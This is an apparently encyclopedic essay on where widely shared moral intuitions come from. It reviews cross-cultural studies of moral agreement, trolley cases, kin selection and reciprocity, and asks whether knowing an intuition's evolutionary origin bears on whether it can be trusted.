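# Where shared moral intuitions come from, and whether their origins make them trustworthy

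## What moral intuitions are and what explaining them means

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious inference from other beliefs. Someone hears that a man let his brother go hungry while his own barn was full, and it strikes her as wrong before she has consulted any moral theory. Some intuitions seem to turn up almost everywhere: that people should help their relatives, share fairly, return favours and avoid incest, and that they should not kill one person as a means of saving others. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have tried to explain where such intuitions come from. Some appeal to natural selection, some to what children learn, and some to how customs spread and die out. Philosophers also ask whether knowing the origin of an intuition gives us reason to trust or doubt it.

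Psychologists and philosophers use the word "intuition" somewhat differently. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt defined a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. He contrasted it with moral reasoning, which is slower, takes effort, and involves at least some steps the person is aware of.

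Speed matters less to philosophers. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* sets out a common view on which a person has an intuition when something seems true to them, much as a straight stick half under water seems bent. The stick still seems bent to people who know it is straight, and a moral claim can likewise still seem true to someone who has decided on balance to reject it. A claim may also seem true only after some reflection. One example is the claim that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Its appeal comes mostly from thinking it through, and hardly at all from feeling. Bedke objects that the psychologists' category, without finer distinctions, would include hunches and impulses in which no proposition seems true to anyone.

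In both usages, an intuition is not reached by inference, which is why the broad definition above requires neither speed nor feeling. In both, an intuition can also persist after the person has rejected it. Haidt allows that a person may argue herself out of a strong intuitive verdict and sincerely state a new one while the old verdict remains underneath.

An emotion alone is not a moral intuition. People can feel disgust at a wound or anger at the weather without judging that anyone has done wrong. Some philosophers think we have moral intuitions by feeling emotions, so that feeling indignant at an act is how the act appears unjust to us. Even on that view, an emotion is a moral intuition only if it includes a moral verdict.

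A considered principle differs from an intuition in how a person comes to hold it, and it need not be more general. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that the duty to keep promises was self-evident. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the good they produce, may infer the same duty from the effects of breaking promises. In ordinary philosophical practice, as Bedke describes it, people start with many intuitions and look for the theory that best explains the pattern in them. They may end up rejecting some of those intuitions.

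Rules of etiquette are harder to distinguish from moral intuitions, because they too come to mind without inference. To tell the two apart, the psychologists Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, and whether people could change the rule. On Turiel's account, even young children treat rules against harm and injustice as unalterable and valid everywhere, but treat rules about, say, forms of address as local agreements. But Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, review studies in which Indians and Brazilians, compared with Americans, treated as moral many matters that Westerners leave to convention or personal choice, including purity and loyalty. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, also points out that people often moralise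 norms that could easily have been otherwise. So how a person treats a rule is a better guide to whether it is moral for them than what the rule is about. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to eat one's dead dog, even in a country where everybody does it, has a moral intuition.

### The examples

The duty to help kin is one of the main examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. Many people believe they owe more to their family than to others. If a woman can pay for only one operation and pays for a stranger's instead of her sister's, she seems to have failed her sister, even if the stranger needed it just as much.

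The intuition in favour of equal division applies to people with equal claims. If two labourers do the same day's work and their employer leaves one sum of money for both, half each seems right. A labourer who proposes an eighty-twenty split seems to owe the other an explanation.

People consider the intention behind an act as well as its result. A man shoves his neighbour at the top of a staircase, but the neighbour catches the rail and is unhurt. Another man trips, falls against his neighbour and breaks the neighbour's leg. The shove seems worse to many people, although it hurt no one. Experimenters vary intention and outcome separately to find out how much each affects people's judgments. Barrett notes that the relative weight of the two appears to differ between people and between settings.

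The standard case for incest is a story of Haidt's. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together in France, agree to try having sex. Julie is taking birth control pills and Mark uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people who hear this say immediately that it was wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used two kinds of contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer, though in the story nobody does. Many end up saying that they cannot explain why it is wrong but know that it is, which Haidt and his colleagues call moral dumbfounding.

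Haidt took dumbfounding as a sign that people usually reason after they reach a verdict, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. He offered this as a plausible model, not an established fact. It is open to doubt because a person can respond to a real feature of a situation that she can't put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a chess master who sees that a move is best before being able to say why.

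The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley cases. She imagined a runaway trolley whose driver can steer away from five workmen onto a spur where there is one. She asked why the driver may do this when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man to give his organs to five dying patients. She answered that the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, and that killing the one is worse, whereas the driver kills people whichever way he goes. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander and added further variants. Three of these cases are now standard, and the versions below follow the wording given to participants in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020).

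In Switch, a man standing by a railway sees an empty boxcar rolling out of control, so fast that it will kill anyone it hits. Five people are on the main track ahead, and one person is on a side track that does not rejoin it. If the man does nothing, the boxcar will hit the five, but he can flip a switch beside him to send it down the side track, where it will hit the one.

Loop is the same except that the side track curves back towards the five. If the man flips the switch, the boxcar will hit the one person, whose body will stop it. If nobody were standing there, the boxcar would go round the loop and kill the five anyway.

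In Footbridge, the man is on a bridge over the track, between the approaching boxcar and the five people. A large person next to him is heavy enough to slow the boxcar, but the man himself is too light. If he pushes the large person off the bridge, the boxcar will hit that person and slow down, and the five will live.

In each case, one person dies and five live if the man acts, but the verdicts differ. Thomson thought that he may flip the switch in Switch, and also in Loop, because a little extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. She admitted that some people feel more discomfort about Loop. Everybody she asked about Footbridge said that he may not push. Foot held that killing one is worse than letting five die. A bystander who stands still kills nobody, so Foot's principle implies that he must leave the switch alone. Thomson gave up the principle because she was surer that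 he may flip the switch.

Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways that psychologists have studied. The first is that the large person's death in Footbridge is a means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect. Thomson's test for this is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the man acts. The five could still be saved in Switch but not in Footbridge. The second difference is personal force, since the man has to push his victim in Footbridge. Loop shares the first feature with Footbridge but not the second, because the man needs the victim's body but never touches him. This may be why Loop falls between the other two in surveys. In each of the 42 countries that Awad and colleagues covered, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge.

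### Capacity, content and felt authority

Someone explaining a moral intuition may be trying to explain the capacity to judge acts right or wrong at all, the content of the judgement (for instance, that sisters come before strangers), or its felt authority, the sense that it binds people whatever they want. A complete explanation of one can leave the others unexplained. For example, an explanation of why people judge that they should help kin may not explain why they can make moral judgements, or why this duty feels binding.

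The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed an evolutionary history of the capacity for moral judgement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. On his account, early human ancestors lived in coalitions that depended on a weak and unreliable altruism, and they had to spend a lot of time making peace after quarrels. Those who could judge how one ought to behave, and act on that judgement, were more reliable partners and could live in larger groups. If this is correct, it would explain why humans think in terms of "ought", but it would do little to explain why they think a sister has a stronger claim to help than a stranger. A group might have kept the peace just as well under a rule that the neediest come first.

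Kin selection might explain the content of some moral intuitions, such as the intuition that we should help family. Relatives share genes, so a tendency to help them can spread even when helping leaves the helper worse off. A fondness for family that arose this way could well push human judgements in the same direction. But many animals favour their kin without, as far as anyone can tell, believing they have a duty to. Kin selection can explain these animals' preference, but explaining the moral judgement requires something more.

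Fondness does not explain the authority either. A man who cannot stand his brother may still feel that he has to take him in when his brother loses his house. The capacity for moral judgement alone does not explain this feeling, since he could judge that taking in a brother is a fine thing to do without feeling obliged to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can know whether the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation without knowing where the content of moral judgements comes from. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and a by-product is a side effect of such a trait. If the capacity is an adaptation, people may still reach some of their moral views by free reflection, as they do in physics. If it is only a by-product of general intelligence, old emotional dispositions may still have shaped what people judge.

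### Evolved, innate, learned and cultural

Biologists distinguish between the ultimate explanation of a trait, which is why it spread in a population, and the proximate explanation, which is what produces it in an individual. Kin selection is an ultimate explanation of parental care. The proximate explanation involves hormones, the sight of a baby's face, and what the parent has learned about how parents behave. The two explanations are compatible, but people often mistake the ultimate one for a hidden motive and conclude that parents love their children only in order to spread their genes. Biologists call an act altruistic when it raises another creature's reproductive success and lowers the actor's own, so they can apply the word to creatures that have no motives at all.

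Calling a trait innate or learned gives a proximate explanation of it. Here, a trait is innate if it develops reliably without the person having to learn it from particular experiences. It can appear after birth, as a beard does. A trait is learned if the person gets it from experience, including other people's example and correction. Cultural evolution happens when some socially learned variants spread more than others, changing what a population believes and does. It therefore supplies ultimate explanations, as natural selection does, for things that each individual has to learn.

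A single intuition can have all of these origins. Suppose a man believes he ought to bring up his dead brother's children. He may be innately disposed to grow attached to the people he grew up with, a tendency natural selection favoured because those people were mostly his relatives. He had to learn which children count, such as nephews but not godchildren, or the reverse. The rule he learned may have become common because communities that kept it lost fewer children, or because others admired and copied them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that evolved feelings may have helped shape "family first" customs, which then inform people's judgements. So even if the man learned his duty from his parents, evolution may still have played a part. It is more useful to ask how much each influence contributed, and to which part of the judgement.

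### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Even if we knew all this about the man and his nephews, whether he ought to take them in would be a separate question. Barrett distinguishes two uses of the word "morality", a descriptive one for what people judge to be good or bad and a normative one for what is good or bad. The explanations so far concern morality in the descriptive sense. Whether they also bear on the normative question depends on what kind of cause they uncover, which is easiest to see outside ethics.

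The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from arithmetic in which a woman believes that there is at least one prime number between 5,000 and 10,000. When someone asks her why, she gives a proof that for any whole number *n* greater than 1 there is a prime between *n* and 2*n*. Her belief follows when *n* is 5,000. The proof caused her belief and is also a good reason for it, so learning the cause should not lower her confidence.

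Now suppose she never saw a proof, and a hypnotist planted the belief along with an urge to make up reasons for it. When she learns this, she should become less confident, because the hypnotist could just as easily have planted the opposite belief. She has lost her grounds for the belief, though that doesn't make it false, and she can recover them by working through the proof.

Moral intuitions do not come with proofs, so they may be more like perceptions than like proven conclusions. A person who looks at a green apple believes that it is green without inferring this from anything. Her belief is caused by light entering her eyes, which are a product of natural selection. That gives her no reason to doubt it, because the apple's colour is part of the cause, and the same eyes would have led her to a different belief if the apple had been red. An evolutionary origin therefore does not by itself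 count against a belief. There is reason for doubt if the process that produced the belief had no connection with the facts, and philosophers who claim this about moral beliefs are making debunking arguments.

Such a claim is harder to establish than the existence of an evolutionary cause, because a belief can have more than one cause. A mother who learns that natural selection favoured devoted parents has found one cause of her belief that she owes her children special care. She may also believe it because she sees that they depend on her, and the evolutionary finding does not rule that out.

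## How far moral judgements agree across societies

Before we can explain why people everywhere share a moral intuition, we have to know whether they do, and that depends on what counts as sharing one. Suppose a father with no food takes yams from a neighbour's garden to feed his children, and people in two villages hear about it.

Suppose people in two villages judge a father who took a neighbour's food to feed his hungry children. The villages share a topic if both have some rule about taking other people's food, whatever the rule is. They share approval if people in both think it good to respect property and to feed one's children. They share a ranking if people in both put the children's hunger above the neighbour's claim, or both put it below. They share a verdict if people in both say the father did nothing wrong. Villagers who approve of the same things can still disagree about the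 father because they rank the two duties differently, and they can also agree about him for different reasons. Someone who calls a moral intuition universal could mean any of these four kinds of agreement, and evidence for one may tell us little about the others.

### Approval of the same behaviours

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory of morality-as-cooperation in 60 societies. The theory holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living and working together. They derived seven such solutions from game theory and evolutionary biology: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. The theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven as morally good.

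The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live). The 60 societies are a random sample stratified by world region, which is designed to reduce, but can't remove, the problem that neighbouring cultures copy one another. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Curry and colleagues took the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labelled as about ethics or norms and added more by keyword search. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

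Coders then noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 761 paragraphs that did, which yielded 962 observations because some paragraphs mentioned several behaviours. The behaviour was presented as good in 961 of these. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

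The data that Curry and his colleagues collected support a narrower claim than his statement, in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." They looked for approval of seven behaviours in each of 60 societies and found it in 264 of the 420 possible cases, an average of 4.4 behaviours per society. In the other 156 cases, the ethnographies contained nothing on whether people approved. Approval of all seven appeared in only two societies, the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan, and the Somali and the Khasi had just one each. Respect for property appeared in 90 per cent of the societies, helping kin in 78, helping the group in 73, reciprocity in 72, deference in 58, bravery in 53 and fair division in 15.

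When a society's records don't mention one of the seven behaviours, Curry and colleagues treat the gap as missing data. This is reasonable, because the ethnographers had not set out to ask about these behaviours and wrote down what happened to come up. The coders also found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). But this correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between societies, so sparse records may not fully explain the gaps.

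Treating silence as missing data also limits what could count against the theory. If a society did not care about bravery, its record would look the same as that of a society whose ethnographer never raised the subject. Only a passage that condemned bravery would be a counterexample. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any passage describing explicit indifference and that there were none, although they had not asked the coders to record it. The study therefore found no society in the sample that condemns any of the seven behaviours, which is weaker than finding that every society approves of all seven.

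The lack of an explicit rule can be hard to interpret. For example, in a study that Curry and colleagues summarise, Thornhill found explicit prohibitions of incest in only 33 of 129 societies. People without such a rule may have no objection to incest, or they may find it so unthinkable that nobody has bothered to forbid it.

The coding rules made approval easier to find, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. An ethnographer can write that property rights in a field pass from a man to his sister's son without ever having heard anyone praise the arrangement. Ethnographers also chose words such as "theft" and "cowardice", which already express blame in English. These rules could matter most for property, which had more observations (219) than any other behaviour.

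Some categories are also broad enough to include opposite views. The codebook counts both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity, so a society that honours vengeance and one that honours forgiveness would both count as approving of it. Respecting property includes not stealing, but only "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues add that societies differed considerably over who could own what, and property sometimes included other people. Surveys of narrower behaviours have found less agreement. In earlier work that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge, and kin groups could legitimately avenge a killing in 90 of 168.

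To test how reliably coders could recognise the seven behaviours, a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that two of the authors had picked out after reading everything. The two sets of codes matched in 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87 per cent. Most paragraphs don't mention most of the behaviours, so coders would often agree by chance that one was absent. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and only 0.14 for fair division.

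The coders disagreed about fairness because they defined it differently. The third coder had counted general praise for sharing, while the authors wanted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. Both sides saw fairness in 22 cases, the authors alone in 37, and the third coder alone in 148. They then resolved every discrepancy through discussion, which left 17 observations of fairness in nine societies. None of these disagreements was about whether a behaviour was good or bad, so they do not undermine the near-unanimous result. But they do make the figure of 15 per cent for fairness nearly useless as an estimate of how many societies value it, because the third coder's definition would have produced a much higher one.

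In one of four commentaries that *Current Anthropology* printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory. He has utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight, and he pointed out that communities of anarchists would reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such cases, found none in their 60 societies, and regard such people as outliers. This is a fair defence of a claim about societies, but it does not support the claim about "everyone everywhere", because an ethnographer may record what most villagers say and miss the one who disagrees.

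Bloom also thought that the seven behaviours leave out some of the best candidates for moral universals. He guessed that a person who walked into any community in the world and punched somebody in the face would be held to account. He doubted that people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig think of him as a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge hitting by its context, condemning battery but not punishment or self-defence. They also suggest ways that sexual morality might serve cooperation. For example, adultery may seem wrong because it breaks an exchange of sexual exclusivity for support. They hope others will test these hypotheses.

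The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that people often condemn the more cooperative option. Curry and colleagues had predicted that people will judge a cooperative act bad only if it interferes with a larger form of cooperation. Sacrificing one person to save five looks like the larger form, yet people reject it in cases like Footbridge. Curry and colleagues replied that moral rules are strategies tied to particular conditions, and that people do not work out which act has the best results. That is plausible, but it gives up part of their prediction, because if people keep to a rule even when breaking it would serve cooperation better, the larger form of cooperation does not always determine what they judge to be bad.

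### A word count across 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program to extend the survey. They listed words for each of the seven values, including words for violations. The heroism list, for example, includes both "gallant" and "cowardly", and they count generosity as well as bravery as heroism. The program calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, 196 of which were not in the original sample.

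They concluded that most of the seven values are present in most societies, with small differences between regions. Heroism varied most, with words about it making up 0.91 per cent of the text on European societies and 0.27 per cent of the text on North American ones. Even for heroism, region accounted for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between paragraphs, and for property only 0.4 per cent. How people made their living accounted for about 2 per cent at most. The 2019 study had found no significant regional differences, but it had far less data and recorded only whether a value was present in a society.

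Alfano and colleagues found that in about 80 per cent of paragraphs, the word counts matched the earlier hand codes on whether a value was present, but the counts also produced many false alarms. Human coders had found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The counts flagged 110 of these, along with 469 where the coders had found none. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. Fairness appeared in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies by word count, compared with 15 per cent by hand coding.

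Alfano and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. Word frequencies were much the same in the original societies and the added ones, so they infer that the errors were similar too, and that the values are about equally common in both. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the same words going with the same values in places where nobody has checked.

Counting words also does not distinguish approval from disapproval. A paragraph reporting that it is good to help one's family gets the same score as one reporting that it is bad. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably not a major problem, because approval was almost unanimous in the first study. But their survey on its own is better evidence of shared topics than of shared approval. It indicates that ethnographers who write about ethics in most societies discuss family, groups, debts, courage and so on.

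Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reports that among the Navajo every debt must be repaid, while another reports that they have no conception of a moral obligation to reciprocate. A third reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. The paragraphs also describe admiration for theft in several societies. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, relatives on the Pacific island of Wogeo laughed when their boys raided another village's gardens, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other.

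Alfano and colleagues read these cases as competition between values, with courage outweighing property. This fits the thefts fairly well, since the ethnographers say that people admired the daring. It fits the !Kung less well, because the ethnographer describes a value as missing, not outweighed. The !Kung might still admire courage in forms other than fighting, such as bearing pain. If they do not, they are indifferent to courage, and the earlier study would have recorded them as a blank.

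### The ranking of values

The philosopher David Wong raised the problem of conflicts between values in his commentary on the 2019 article. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men belonged to a tradition that prized filial loyalty and justice, but they ranked the two differently.

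The 60-society study recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, so it could not test whether societies rank moral values the same way. From their reading, Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some peoples felt an overwhelming obligation to take revenge while others gave it up for the sake of peace. A single people can also be divided. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer of Montenegro who found that tribesmen outside a feud badly wanted it to end, yet deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge.

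Moral foundations theory allows for this kind of variation. Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that a small set of moral concerns is available to people everywhere and that cultures build on them differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To count as a foundation, a concern should come up often when people judge conduct that does not affect them, provoke an automatic emotional response, and be widespread, though not necessarily universal. There should also be evidence that people are innately prepared for it and an evolutionary model of how that came about.

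Each theory omits something that the other includes. Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory has no separate categories for kinship, reciprocity, bravery or property. Bentahila and colleagues object that morality-as-cooperation neglects disgust, which the purity foundation covers. Curry and colleagues say that people moralise disgust only when avoiding something solves a cooperative problem, as with corpses that might infect others, and that nobody moralises a dislike of rotten food. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether such theories cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment.

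Researchers measure the foundations with a questionnaire. They ask people how relevant various considerations are when deciding whether something is right or wrong, and how far they agree with certain statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. The scores measure how much weight people give to each concern, so they are evidence of how people rank the concerns. American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. If people in one country weigh these concerns differently, a single ranking for all of humanity seems unlikely.

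An early questionnaire study compared 2,258 people from Eastern cultures with 104,893 from Western ones and found almost no difference. Curry and colleagues report that the Eastern group scored higher by 0.08 standard deviations on loyalty, 0.06 on purity and less than 0.04 on the rest. There are two reasons to doubt that these results describe East and West. All the participants had found an American academic website and answered in English, so they may have had more in common with each other than with their neighbours. And when Iurino and Saucier tested a short form of the questionnaire in 27 countries, people's patterns of response differed too much for a given score to mean the same thing in each.

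Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the questionnaire to deal with such problems. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study.) They divided fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards in line with effort or merit). In their largest study, they gave the new version to 3,902 people in 19 populations, in the local languages. It worked well across these populations, and answers on equality and proportionality formed separate scales. But populations differed in how the concerns were related to one another and in which concerns were most closely related to the rest. This fits the view that people share a set of concerns but organise them differently.

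Even people in one society who all approve of fairness can disagree about what is fair, and each may favour the version that pays them better. When one person has done more work than another, equal pay and pay in proportion to work are both fair in some sense. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times the work of another, and the two then judged possible ways to split the earnings. The player who had worked more thought the proportional split fairer, and the other thought the equal split fairer.

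Some moral rankings seem to be shared across societies. In a 1976 study that Curry and colleagues summarise, Newman asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia to rate the seriousness of various offences, and their rankings were broadly the same. People probably agree more easily on how to rank crimes than on how to rank duties, since they can call one crime worse than another without giving up anything valuable. But when Schwartz compared the values of students and teachers in 20 countries, he found that people in communal societies gave more importance to tradition, conformity and benevolence, while people in contractual societies gave more importance to directing their own lives and to the welfare of people in general.

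Agreement between societies also depends on the subject. Weeden and Kurzban, whose results are in the same summary, used surveys from about 90 countries that asked people which acts are justifiable. Country of residence accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in answers about cooperative matters such as lying, but 22 per cent for reproductive matters such as homosexuality. These percentages concern approval, and they suggest that most moral disagreement is between people in the same country.

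### Verdicts on particular cases

Experimenters can ask people in different places about the same act, which ethnographic archives don't allow. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) did this with 237 adults in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. Five of their seven groups lived in small-scale societies: the Tsimane' and the Shuar in South America, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, the Karo Batak in Indonesia and the Sursurunga in Melanesia. Of the other two groups, one lived in a village in western Ukraine and the other in two Californian cities.

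The participants heard seven short stories, in which a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheats a stranger at market, spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief, bribes a witness so that an innocent person takes the punishment, or rapes a woman he does not know. Averaged over the stories, 95.2 per cent of participants chose one of the two bad ratings on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Nobody rated more than one of the seven acts as acceptable. This is perhaps the clearest evidence of moral agreement in any of these studies, although Fessler and colleagues had picked acts they expected nearly everyone to condemn.

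Participants in seven societies rated the same act again, supposing first that a local authority had said it was not bad, then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the act less bad if it was long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had the same effect in four societies, and in the other three the results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. The reductions were largest in the Ukrainian village, smaller among the Californians, and small on Yasawa. People did not generally come to regard the acts as perfectly acceptable in any of the societies.

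These results concern whether people think their moral rules apply to everyone, which is a separate question from whether everyone has the same rules. Fessler and colleagues consider them strong evidence against Turiel's view that people think rules against harm hold everywhere, whatever an authority says. Part of the shift towards milder judgements could come from the scale, because someone who has already answered "extremely bad" can only move to a milder answer. Participants may also have been reporting what people in the other place or time would think. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because people tend to think the past was more moral than the present, yet participants judged past wrongs more leniently. Leniency also varied from story to story within each society, which a general assumption about people long ago would not explain.

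People agree less about how much intentions matter. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked indigenous iTaukei people from the Fijian island of Yasawa, Fijians of Indian descent, and Canadians and Americans to judge stories about accidental harms, failed attempts to harm and intentional harms. The iTaukei on Yasawa have a norm against presuming to know what is in other people's minds. They gave more weight to the outcome and judged accidents more harshly than the other groups did. But when the experimenters drew attention to the character's thoughts, the iTaukei changed their judgements more than the others did. So they can take intentions into account, but perhaps do not usually do so unprompted.

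Barrett led the largest study of this kind, which covered ten societies and several types of wrong, including battery, theft and poisoning a well. If Barrett is right that societies differ in how much weight they give to intention, two societies that both condemn poisoning a well may still disagree about how to judge someone who does it by accident.

Awad and colleagues found the same order of acceptability for the trolley cases in all 42 countries, but no single verdict is known to be as widely shared. Two countries could have the same order even if most people in one would push the large man and hardly anyone in the other would. In an earlier internet study, Hauser and colleagues found no significant difference between Australians, Canadians, Americans and Britons on cases that contrasted killing as a means with killing as a side effect, but those four populations are culturally close.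 People from more distant cultures may answer differently. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Those villagers may still find some sacrifices worse than others, but their answers are a reason not to assume that the rule against killing one person to save others is equally strong everywhere.

The table shows how far the evidence supports calling each intuition universal in each of the four ways. "Open" means none of these studies settles the matter.

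| Intuition | Shared topic | Shared approval | Shared ranking | Shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help kin | Likely | Likely: approval in 78% of 60 societies, condemnation in none | No: family comes before the group only in some societies | Open |
| Share fairly | Likely | Open: 15% on a narrow definition, with wide praise for sharing in general | No: people weigh equality and merit differently | No: people who did different amounts of work disagree |
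| Return favours | Likely | Likely, though one account of the Navajo denies any obligation | No: some put revenge first and others peace | Open |
| Avoid incest | Open: explicit bans in 33 of 129 societies | Open | Open | Open |
| Do not kill one as a means of saving others | Open | Open | Open | Partly: same order of cases in 42 countries, but acceptance may vary |
| Respect property | Likely | Likely within the group: approval in 90% of 60 societies | No: daring outweighs it in some places | Yes for plain theft, in seven societies |
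| Do not seriously harm the innocent | Likely | Likely | Open | Yes for blatant cases in seven societies, less firmly for distant ones |
| Excuse accidents | Open | Open | No: the weight of intention varies | No: Yasawa islanders judge accidents more harshly |

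## Explanations from natural selection

Helping a sister, returning a favour and sharing earnings all take effort or resources, and natural selection tends to remove traits that leave their bearers with fewer descendants. An evolutionary explanation of a moral intuition therefore has to show how people who acted on it could have had more descendants than people who did not. Biologists and psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, which account for different intuitions.

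### Kin selection

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when kin selection favours helping a relative. His condition is now known as Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness, *r*, as the probability that a gene variant taken from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient. This probability is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

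Suppose a woman gives her brother food during a famine. As a result, she raises one fewer child, but he raises three more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours the gift. If he raised only one more child, *rb* would be 0.5 and selection would work against the gift. A cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for selection to favour the same gift.

If kin selection shaped moral intuitions, people should feel more strongly bound to closer relatives, especially when help is easy to give and badly needed, and should ask for less in return. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019) point out in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* that friends have to return favours to keep cooperating, while close relatives can keep receiving help without returning it. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2019) reports in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*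 that most theorists think moral psychology began with caring feelings towards kin and distress at their pain.

But people often do more for distant relatives than Hamilton's rule alone predicts. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* presents a model in which group members reward one another for being generous to the relatives they share. In such a group, a man who neglects his second cousin loses standing with everyone else related to her, so a high level of generosity can evolve even when *r* is small. Part of the duty to kin may therefore depend on reputation. Hamilton's rule alone can't show that a behavior evolved because of kinship. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that in its most general form the rule applies to all cases of natural selection, including those where *r* is zero.

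### Reciprocity

Unrelated people also help each other, although each could often do better by accepting help and giving none. O'Connor illustrates the problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 3. Whatever one neighbour does, the other gets 1 more by not helping. If they meet only once, neither has a selfish reason to help, though both would be better off if both helped.

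In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the help. The payoffs determine how likely the neighbours must be to meet again. Let *w* be the probability, after each meeting, that there will be another. Suppose one neighbour helps until the other fails to help him, then never helps again. If she always helps, she gains 2 at every meeting, for an average total of 2/(1 − *w*). If she never helps, she gains 3 at the first meeting and 1 at each later one, for an average total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Always helping gains her at least as much as never helping when *w* is 1/2 or more. In general, if a helper gives up *c* so that the other person gains *b*, *w* must be at least *c*/*b*; in this example, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2.

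This would explain why people feel obliged to return favours, get angry with those who don't, and are wary of someone who is just passing through. In a village, a man who cheats one neighbour may find that the others have heard about it and refuse to help him. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and O'Connor thinks it helps explain people's interest in gossip. She cites an estimate by Emler that people spend 60 to 70 per cent of their conversations on gossip and managing reputations.

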